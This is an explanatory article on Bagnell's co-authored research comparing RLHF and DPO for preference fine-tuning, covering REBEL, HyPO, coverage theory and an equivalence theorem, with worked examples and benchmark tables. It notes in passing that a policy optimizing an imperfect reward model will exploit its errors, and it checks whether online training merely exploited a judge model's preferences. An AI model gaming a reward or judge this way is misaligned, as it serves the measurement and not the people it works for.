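# J. Andrew Bagnell's Research on Preference Fine-Tuning and RLHF for Language Models

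## Two ways to fine-tune a language model from preferences, and Bagnell's part in their study

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones.

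Two families of methods fine-tune a language model from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model that scores any response, then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the language model directly to the recorded preferences, without a separate reward model. DPO is simpler, takes less compute, and in theory aims at the same result, but RLHF tends to produce better models. Several papers that J. Andrew Bagnell co-wrote try to explain why, or to make RLHF easier.

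### Bagnell's route from robots to language models

Bagnell, who also goes by Drew, is a roboticist who co-founded the self-driving truck company Aurora Innovation. Aurora lists him as its Chief Scientist and as a consulting professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote the three papers discussed here with Gokul Swamy, Wen Sun and others. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step; Bagnell is the eighth of ten authors. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studied how varied the preference data must be for each family of methods to work; he is fourth of five. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) addressed the puzzle itself; he is last of five.

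Two lines of Bagnell's robotics research return in this work. The older one is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), with Bagnell as third author, applied it to the routes that drivers choose. Drivers are inconsistent, so the method gives routes with higher rewards a higher probability, proportional to the exponential of the reward. The same exponential is central to both RLHF and DPO. AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, gave the paper its 2024 Classic Paper award, and the citation lists human-AI alignment among the fields the paper improved.

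The other line is learning from interaction. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied a learner that copies an expert, such as a program that learns to steer a car in a racing game. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one error leads it into situations the expert never encountered, where it errs more. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains. Gao and colleagues suggested that methods which train only on a fixed preference dataset may have the same problem. Swamy and colleagues were less sure that the argument applies to language models, because they normally cannot delete what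 they have written and so have little chance to recover from a mistake.

Bagnell has also written about RLHF under his own name on Aurora's blog. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) called the technique "absolutely instrumental" in getting large language models from gibberish to generally thoughtful answers. He traced it to robotics, claiming in a caption that work on a legged robot was the first to use detailed preference labels to learn a planner. For that work, experts said which of two footsteps they preferred. He added that Aurora uses preference learning on its driving system. In a companion post, *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) listed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, DAgger and RLHF as core techniques, and reported that better data has usually helped Aurora more than cleverer learning.

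### From comparisons to an objective

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the annotator preferred, and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a user who asks for the name of the South African president. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer. Developers collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. The label is only relative, so both responses may be wrong, with the preferred one less wrong than the other.

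To get from labels to scores, most of this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The first step of RLHF is then a classification problem of finding the reward model that makes the recorded labels most probable. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 points to every response to a prompt would leave the fit unchanged. Assigning each response a single reward also cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which do occur when many annotators pool their judgements.

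In the second step the language model becomes a policy π, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training maximizes

J(π) = average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that optimizes it without restraint will exploit its errors.

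The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it isn't symmetric. The objective uses the reverse KL, which averages ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. The forward KL averages ln[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] over responses drawn from π_ref. Because π changes throughout training, estimating the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the current policy, while the forward KL can be estimated from a fixed set of reference responses.

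For example, suppose the policy gives 10% of its probability to one odd response that the reference policy would produce once in a million times, and reduces the probability of every other response by a tenth. The reverse KL is about 1.06, while the forward KL is about 0.11. A file of ten thousand reference responses would almost certainly not contain the odd one.

### One formula, two algorithms

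The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives, for each prompt, β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy does not affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective. This is the exponential rule of 2008, weighted by the reference policy. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

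Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial: sample responses, score them, shift the probabilities a little, repeat. DPO avoids the sum by algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

so that any policy's own probabilities define a reward for which it is optimal. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the two Z terms cancel, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss for one labelled pair:

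−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Minimizing this loss over the dataset is again classification, now with the language model in place of the reward model. Training needs no fresh samples and no separate reward model, only a frozen copy of the reference policy to compute the π_ref terms.

The derivation describes an exact optimum over all responses, but DPO trains only on those in the dataset. Song and colleagues proved that DPO therefore needs much broader data than RLHF, and proposed HyPO, a hybrid that adds a reverse KL penalty on fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealized assumptions, DPO and RLHF still produce the same policy.

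REBEL starts from the same inverted formula and keeps the reward model. The reward is then a known number, and the unknown is the policy that would match it. Gao and colleagues sample two responses y and y′ to a prompt, subtract one copy of the formula from the other so that Z cancels, and minimize the squared mismatch:

( (1/η) · { ln[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − ln[π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)] } − { r(x, y) − r(x, y′) } )²

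The step size η replaces 1/β, and π_t, the policy from the previous round, replaces DPO's fixed reference policy as the anchor. REBEL is short for "regression to relative reward based RL".

This example of one iteration uses invented numbers, with probabilities far larger than real ones. The current policy gives summary y a probability of 0.02 and summary y′ a probability of 0.04. The reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.0, so the target difference is 1.0, and η is set to 0.5. Before any update, both log-ratios are zero and the squared error is 1. After some gradient steps, the probabilities are 0.024 and 0.036. The log-ratios are now 0.18 and −0.11, their difference divided by η is 0.58, and the error has fallen to 0.18. The error reaches zero when the probabilities are, for example, 0.026 and 0.0315. The odds of y against y′ have then risen from 0.50 to 0.82, a factor of e^0.5. Training does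 this for a whole batch of pairs, and the updated policy then generates the next batch.

On the same pair, DPO would use only the fact that y won, while REBEL also uses the size of the gap. If y had led by 3 points, REBEL's target factor would have been 4.5 instead of 1.65.

### What REBEL removes from PPO

The standard algorithm for the second step of RLHF is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues designed in 2017 for tasks such as simulated robot control. PPO uses a value network, a model that predicts how much reward to expect, so that training can take into account whether a response did better than expected. It also clips updates, so that a response stops contributing once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a fixed band around 1. Training a language model with PPO means holding four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy,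 the reward model and the value network.

REBEL drops the value network and the clipping. The second response's reward serves as the baseline for the first response, so no value network is needed. The regression target replaces clipping by setting how far the odds should move, since overshooting it increases the error. Gao and colleagues argue that clipping was a poor safeguard anyway, because it discards training examples without guaranteeing that the new policy stays near the old one.

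REBEL is closely related to the natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade published in 2001 and Bagnell worked on with Jeff Schneider in 2003. A natural gradient step limits how much the model's behaviour changes, measured by KL, whereas an ordinary gradient step limits how far its parameters move. The natural gradient step requires the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for every parameter, making it impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues showed that replacing the log-ratios in REBEL's loss with a linear approximation and solving the resulting least-squares problem in one step gives the natural policy gradient update. REBEL minimizes the original loss with ordinary gradient descent, without forming the matrix.

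They also proved that after T rounds, at least one of the policies produced falls short of any comparison policy by at most the order of √(1/T) + √(Cε). Here ε is the average regression error, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution supplying y′. The error has to be small only on average over the training distribution, which can reasonably be expected of supervised learning. The guarantee is weak when C is large, and C can be enormous for a comparison policy that favours responses the training samples rarely include. The proof also assumes that training starts from a policy that treats all responses as equally likely, whereas in practice it starts from an SFT model.

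### Results in 2024, and what came after

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human summaries and preference labels, using Pythia models of three sizes. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human ones on 600 posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
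| SFT only | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

REBEL's advantage over PPO is modest. At the two smaller model sizes, it leads by about three points, but it also moved slightly further from the SFT model. At the largest size, the PPO figure comes from another group's paper, and the half-point difference is well within the 1.7-point spread across REBEL's three training runs, so the two are effectively tied. REBEL ran faster than PPO and used less memory.

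The iterative DPO row is more informative. Iterative DPO, or online DPO, applies the DPO loss to fresh samples ranked by a reward model. Gao and colleagues implemented it by swapping that loss into their own training loop. The DPO loss ignores the size of the reward gap, and using it lowered the results by seven to eight points. Plain DPO, which uses neither fresh samples nor a reward model, did worse still. At 2.8 billion parameters, it also drifted more than twice as far from the SFT model as PPO did. The reward model scored its summaries about as high as PPO's, but their win rate was 14 points lower when GPT-4 judged them.

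In the main general-chat experiment, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned with REBEL scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the share of prompts on which a judge model prefers its answer to GPT-4-Turbo's after correcting for length. It also averaged 8.16 out of 10 on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions. In another setup in the same paper, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, a stronger reward model picked the best and worst, and REBEL trained on those pairs. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.9% to 48.3% after one round and 50.0% after two. Further rounds did not help, and the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 34.5 to 30.0 by the third, which Bagnell and his coauthors attribute to overfitting.

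DPO reached 44.9% when trained on the same first-round pairs, but only about 28% when trained on the original fixed dataset. Most of the improvement therefore came from fresh responses and a good reward model, and little came from the choice between REBEL's loss and DPO's.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) extended REBEL to conversations of several turns. It appeared within months of REBEL and shared seven of its ten authors, though not Bagnell. Earlier methods trained only on the last turn and took the preceding turns from old transcripts, so the model was never trained to continue a conversation it had helped shape, which is the same problem DAgger addresses. The paper's algorithm, REFUEL, uses the current policy to hold the conversation up to a random turn, samples two replies there, continues both versions to the end and regresses on the difference in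 final reward. With a larger Llama model acting as the user, REFUEL beat both REBEL and DPO, most clearly in the later turns.

REBEL did not become the default, even among its own authors. Swamy and colleagues used DPO as the optimizer in all the experiments in *All Roads*, partly because DPO is so common and partly because REBEL needs a reward model, which a method that trains directly on the preference data does not have. In an April 2026 survey of the field, Liu and colleagues still describe PPO as one of the most widely adopted algorithms for RLHF.

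## Why methods without fresh samples need broader data

In the REBEL experiments, DPO on a fixed dataset drifted more than twice as far from the SFT model as PPO did, even though both methods derive from an objective that penalizes drift. Song and colleagues traced the difference to which responses the penalty applies to. PPO applies it to responses the policy has just generated, while DPO's loss involves only the responses in its dataset and so doesn't directly limit the probabilities of any others. The harm this can do depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses a tuned policy might give.

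### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), assuming the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. If a tuned policy gives a response 20% of the time and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20. A mistake in that response's reward matters 20 times as much under the tuned policy as it did in the training data.

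Global coverage means that a single number, C_global, bounds this ratio for every possible policy and every response. A policy could put all its probability on one response, so the reference policy must give each possible response a probability of at least 1/C_global. Since probabilities sum to 1, this condition, read literally, requires C_global to be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10²⁴⁹ possible texts of 53 tokens, the maximum length in the paper's summarization experiments.

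Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference policy. The bound, C_local, grows with the permitted KL but never exceeds C_global.

### A counterexample with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, so its probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Let β be 1 and let the true rewards of the first two responses be 0.18 and −0.22. The best policy is then (0.6, 0.4, 0).

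Suppose a DPO policy's implicit reward, the one its own probabilities define, is 0.1 too low on both of the first two responses. The mean squared error on the training distribution is only 0.01. The 0.1 shortfall multiplies each response's probability by e^−0.1, or 0.905, so the first response has a probability of 0.543 and the second 0.362. The third response gets the remaining 0.095. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the reverse KL is infinite and the DPO policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

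This does not show up in the DPO loss, which depends only on the odds between the two responses in a pair. Those odds are still 3 to 2, as in the best policy. A policy of (0.06, 0.04, 0.9) would have the same loss. Even when Song and colleagues excluded such extreme cases by assuming that the implicit reward is nearly right, DPO could still fail. They proved a similar result for Identity Preference Optimization, another offline method, and conjectured that it holds for other methods of this kind.

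Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gave the third response once in a billion times, the DPO policy's reverse KL would be about 1.7 instead of infinite. That is still some 80 times the best policy's reverse KL of about 0.02.

### The two guarantees

Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the best achievable score is at most of the order of

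- C_global · √ε for DPO
- C_local · √ε for RLHF

Both proofs use the same argument. Each method produces a policy that is optimal for a learned reward, which is the reward model in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO. This policy can do worse than the best policy on the true reward only if the learned reward has errors on responses that either policy gives. Training limits the error on the reference policy's responses. Measuring the squared error on the other two policies' responses instead can increase it by a factor of C for each policy, or C² in total, and taking the square root leaves a factor of C.

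RLHF can use the smaller constant because its reverse KL is bounded. The tuned policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its reward gain over the reference must therefore be at least β times its KL. If the learned rewards all lie between −R′ and R′, the gain is at most 2R′, so the KL is at most 2R′/β. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 40.

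The RLHF guarantee can also be weak. In the earlier example of a policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 10% of the time, the reverse KL is only about 1, but the ratio for that response is 100,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C_local can grow exponentially, and their theorem is useful only when C_local is moderate.

The result is consistent with the derivation of DPO from the RLHF objective. That derivation holds only if the implicit reward is right on every response, whereas supervised learning can at best make it right on average over the training distribution.

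*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, restates the separation but attributes it to exploration, since online methods generate their own data and can find good responses that the dataset lacks. Song and colleagues instead argue that the fresh samples keep the policy near the reference policy. In their analysis, the reward model is learned from the same fixed dataset that DPO uses.

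### The assumption behind the separation

The RLHF guarantee assumes that learned rewards are bounded on every response, including those no annotator has compared. Song and colleagues make no such assumption for DPO. Without this assumption, RLHF also fails on the three-response example, because the reward model could give the third response an unlimited reward, which would shift the policy's probability to that response.

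They defend the assumption of bounded rewards by arguing that it matches practice for PPO but not for DPO. Engineers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's output before PPO uses it, so the policy trains only on bounded rewards. DPO's reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio, and no natural class of language models keeps that ratio bounded for every response. In the one-in-a-billion version of the example, the DPO policy's implicit rewards are 0.08 and −0.32 for the first two responses and 18.4 for the third, which a reward model capped at 1 could not produce.

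This is a reasonable description of how people train models, but it makes the separation less fundamental than it first looks. Song and colleagues proved that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if one could discard in advance every policy with a reverse KL above 2R′/β. DPO has no means of enforcing that limit.

### HyPO adds the missing penalty

No one can check every possible language model and exclude those too far from the reference policy, so Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) replaces the limit on distance with a penalty. Its loss is the standard DPO loss on the fixed dataset plus λ times the reverse KL, estimated from responses the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels or reward model. The policy generates two per prompt, and a simple reinforcement-learning update lowers the probability of the one that deviates more from the reference policy.

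Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarization task, using GPT-4 as the judge. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO cut the reverse KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger. Win rates also rose, but the four-point gain for the smaller model is less certain because each method's results at that size varied by about 2.5 points between runs. When both methods trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference policy.

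The chat results are weaker. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO reached 28.4%. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 out of 10, about the same as the untuned model's 8.10, while DPO lowered the score to 7.75. HyPO's chat training also included a penalty on long responses, so some of its advantage over DPO may come from that penalty.

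HyPO needs no reward model or value network, so it keeps DPO's low memory use, but it is slower. Song and colleagues report that the chat run took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO, and that summarization took 4 to 5 hours instead of 1 to 2.

PPO still does better than HyPO. Its win rates in the REBEL experiments were about 5 points above HyPO's with the smaller model and 17 points above with the larger. Part of the larger difference may come from the set-up, because DPO also scored 9 points higher with the larger model in the REBEL experiments than in the HyPO paper. But Song and colleagues took HyPO's lower scores as a sign that coverage may not fully explain why online RLHF works better. They suggested that a separate reward model might generalize better to new responses. Swamy and colleagues also argued in 2025 that coverage does not explain the whole gap.

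### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair. The loss still falls as long as the rejected response's probability drops by a larger proportion. The probability taken from both must go to other responses, which may be outside the dataset.

Song and colleagues argue that this can be desirable. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a good policy should move away from all of them. To do so successfully, the model has to infer from those responses which unseen ones are better.

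Bagnell and his coauthors tested this in a small simulation with 100 possible responses. Each response had sixteen numerical features, and its reward was a weighted sum of them. The simulated annotator labelled 10,000 pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses, and the best response was among the other 50. The 50 covered responses varied enough in their features to determine all sixteen weights, and therefore the reward of every response. This milder kind of coverage requires the data to span the features but not to contain every response. Both DPO and online RLHF lowered the average probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, even though it was not in the labelled pairs.

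In a second simulation, the 500 responses shared no features, so comparing two of them gave no information about the others. The data covered half of the responses. DPO again moved probability to the unseen ones, but this time the data gave no basis for favoring good ones over bad.

Language models fall between these cases. Similar texts do share features, but no one can check whether the true reward is a simple function of those features. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which features are misleading.

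Their example has four responses. In one version, the reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, two rare responses 5% of the time each and a worthless one 40% of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner knows this but not which is which. About one in eight datasets of ten pairs contains neither rare response, so the learner can't tell from the data which one is better. If it guesses wrong, DPO with β = 0.1 gives the bad rare response a probability of 94% and cuts the safe one from 50% to 6%. The average true reward falls from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.03.

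The preferred response becomes less likely here too, but this time because the model has extrapolated wrongly. Its probability can therefore fall whether training is going well or badly.

### An offline method with weaker requirements

Huang and colleagues proposed χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO) to prevent this kind of failure. Like DPO, it trains only on a fixed preference dataset, but it replaces ln z in DPO's loss with z + ln z, where z is the probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The extra term is equivalent to adding the chi-squared divergence to the objective as a second penalty. Up to constants, this divergence is the average of z over the policy's own responses.

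This penalty is far more sensitive than KL to rare responses. In the one-in-a-million example, the average of z is about 10,000. The best policy under the combined penalty can increase a response's probability by at most a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of rewards. Under KL alone, the factor can reach e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 490 million.

In the four-response example, χPO with the same wrong guess and the same β gives the safe response a probability of 72% and the bad one 26%. The average true reward is 0.36, slightly above the reference policy's.

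Huang and colleagues proved that with n labelled pairs and a suitable β, χPO's reward is lower than any comparison policy's by at most the order of √(C/n). Here C is the average of z over the comparison policy's responses, so the data need only cover that policy. This requirement is weaker than either condition in Song and colleagues' theorems. Song and colleagues had conjectured that RLHF with an ordinary KL penalty could not work under such weak coverage, because a small KL still allows huge probability ratios.

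DPO therefore needs global coverage because of its loss, not because it trains offline. However, the theorem assumes that implicit rewards are bounded, which Song and colleagues declined to assume for DPO. Huang and colleagues answer that one can measure the bound and control it by clipping, but the clipping in their loss acts only on pairs in the dataset. For all other responses, the bound remains an assumption about the model. The ideal β also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model as well. Huang and colleagues proved that if preferences can be circular, no offline algorithm can succeed with coverage of only a single good policy.

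Their experiments on TL;DR, with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge, fit the theory. With standard settings (β = 0.05 and one pass over the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. When β was ten times smaller, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. χPO therefore degraded much less than DPO with more passes or a smaller β, but it did not clearly improve on well-tuned DPO.

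### Fresh labels and changing coverage

Song and colleagues treated coverage as fixed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied how coverage changes over rounds of online DPO, with an annotator labelling a batch of fresh pairs in each round. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one, so its responses cover the best policy better and make the next batch more informative.

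To reach an error of ε, this procedure needs a number of labels proportional to C · ln(1/ε), where C measures how badly the initial policy covers the best one. Any method that learns only from labels on the initial policy's responses needs at least on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

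The lower bound covers both χPO and standard RLHF, whose reward model learns from a fixed set of labels. In Song and colleagues' analysis, unlabelled samples are enough to help, whereas the advantage Kim and colleagues found comes from new labels. Kim and colleagues also found that two rounds of sampling can replace many, with no dependence on C, if the developer chooses a set of responses to compare that spans the relevant features.

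A model's own responses can be less effective training data than a fixed dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that they were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. The paper explains this difference by dividing training into an early stage, which benefits from diverse data, and a later stage, which benefits from high-quality data. This is compatible with the coverage account, since a model in the early stage may not yet produce responses varied enough to learn from.

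*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) instead examines whether the gap comes from what each model can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If neither model is limited and optimization is perfect, the two methods perform equally well, but when data is finite, DPO needs more of it to match RLHF.

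## When direct fitting and reinforcement learning should agree, and why they do not

In standard RLHF, people stop giving labels before the policy starts training. A reward model then scores each new response, but it was trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses. Swamy and colleagues asked how the extra step of training a reward model could help at all.

### Nothing new arrives after the labels

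By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model is built from the preference data and the language model it started from, and DPO has access to both. Sampling from the policy adds no information either. A new summary contains no human judgement, and a language model observes nothing new about the world by writing one, unlike a robot, which makes new observations when it moves. The reward model ranks new summaries by predicting from the old labels.

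In principle, RLHF doesn't need fresh samples. Given a reward model, soft value iteration could calculate the best policy exactly by working backwards from complete responses to the first token. That calculation is far too large for texts of 53 tokens, so in practice RLHF uses sampling instead. The fresh samples help with the computation but add no new information about what people prefer.

An earlier version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues makes a similar point about SPIN, a method that samples from the policy but uses no reward model. SPIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a human-written response as preferred and the policy's own sample as rejected. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of SFT, because pushing down the policy's own samples has no effect on average. Suppose a policy gives one response a probability of 75% and another 25%.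 Moving a small amount of probability δ from the second to the first changes their log-probabilities by about δ/0.75 and −δ/0.25. Weighted by how often the policy produces each response, these changes become δ and −δ, which cancel.

### The equivalence theorem

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a prompt, A and B, 100 times and prefer A 75 times. RLHF first fits rewards to these comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring A is σ(r_A − r_B), which equals 0.75 when the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. RLHF then trains a policy to maximize average reward plus entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Adding entropy is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy with β = 1. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so A gets three times as much probability as B, or 75%.

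Direct fitting uses the policy's own log-probabilities as the rewards:

σ(ln π(A) − ln π(B)) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) = π(A)

This matches the record when π(A) is 75%, the same answer as before.

Adding a reference policy changes the result, but the two methods still agree. If the reference policy gives A 20% and B 80%, RLHF with β = 1 multiplies A's odds of 1 to 4 by three, which gives A about 43%. DPO solves ln[π(A)/0.2] − ln[π(B)/0.8] = ln 3, which also gives A about 43%.

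Swamy and colleagues state their general result in terms of two kinds of reward model. A "global" one is the usual kind. Developers build it by replacing the last step of a language model, which produces next-token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number for the whole response. A "local" one is the log-probability that some policy gives the response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Without a reference policy, DPO amounts to fitting a local reward model.

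If the global reward models can express exactly the same reward functions as the local ones, both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best fits. Each best-fitting reward r equals ln π for some policy π that direct fitting also finds. The reinforcement-learning step looks for the policy whose probabilities are proportional to e^r, which is π because e^(ln π) = π. RLHF therefore reaches the same policy as direct fitting, but with an extra step.

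The proof assumes exact optimization in both stages and, most importantly, matching classes, meaning that reward models and policies can express the same rewards. With a reference policy, it also assumes realizability, meaning that the language model can represent the policies that would fit the data best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. Without realizability, the model may be unable to represent the best policy, and RLHF and DPO may produce different approximations to it.

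### How the theorem fits with the coverage result

These assumptions do not include coverage, whereas Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs much better coverage than RLHF. The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about which reward functions a reward model can represent.

Suppose there is a third answer, C, alongside the same A and B, and no annotator has seen it. The reference policy gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%, with β = 1. As in the earlier three-response example, a DPO policy that gives C 90% can fit the data as well as one that gives it 1%. The data don't determine an unrestricted reward model's score for C either, so RLHF can end up at any of the same policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that these two sets of optima are identical, but not that every policy in them is good or that two training runs would pick the same one.

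However, Song and colleagues assumed bounded rewards only for RLHF. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, and A must lead B by ln 3, then RLHF can give C a probability of at most 3.6%, while DPO can still give it 90%. The classes no longer match, so the 2024 separation theorem applies instead of the equivalence theorem. Both theorems are correct, and which one is closer to practice depends on how tightly training and clipping limit the rewards a model assigns to responses that nobody has compared.

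### Online and offline DPO under the same conditions

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether this agreement holds in practice. They compared offline and online DPO on the TL;DR summarization task, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both methods used the same loss, hyperparameters, SFT checkpoint and set of about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model also started from that checkpoint, with one linear layer added, and trained on those comparisons.

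For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. The policy generated these summaries once, before training, rather than continuously as in PPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion |
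|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass over the data | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Longer training does not explain the difference. Online DPO from the SFT model takes as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO, and its win rate is about six points higher at both model sizes. Online DPO from the DPO model takes as many total steps as two passes of offline DPO, and its win rate is seven points higher at 1.4 billion parameters. There is no two-pass run at 2.8 billion. A win rate measured on 600 posts has a standard error of about two points, so the results at 2.8 billion do not reliably show which online method is better.

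The last row is the most surprising, because the reward model learned from comparisons that the DPO policy had already trained on, yet it could still improve that policy. To check whether online training was merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies without a judge in an earlier version of the paper. They used the likelihood of the preference data combined with the reverse KL penalty, and online DPO still scored better than offline DPO. The offline DPO baseline was also strong. They tuned it for a long time, and it scored well above the figures in earlier papers.

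They say the gap contradicts their theory, and argue that imperfect optimization is an unlikely cause because it affects both methods equally. But the experiment also departs from the theorem because online DPO uses only the reward model's rankings, not its scores. In the example with A and B, the reward model would rank A first every time, so online DPO would push A's probability past 75%. Each online pair also consists of the highest- and lowest-ranked of 25 summaries, while an offline pair is whichever two summaries an annotator happened to compare. These cleaner, more contrasting pairs could explain some of the gap. Sharper probabilities alone should matter less, because the models almost always wrote their most likely next token during the evaluation.

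### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues examined five other explanations before proposing their own, which is that reward models are easier to learn than policies. In the text they submitted to ICLR 2026, they moved the five alternatives to an appendix and wrote that their experiments rule them out. In the introduction, they concede that this is hard to do conclusively, and the evidence fits that more cautious claim better.

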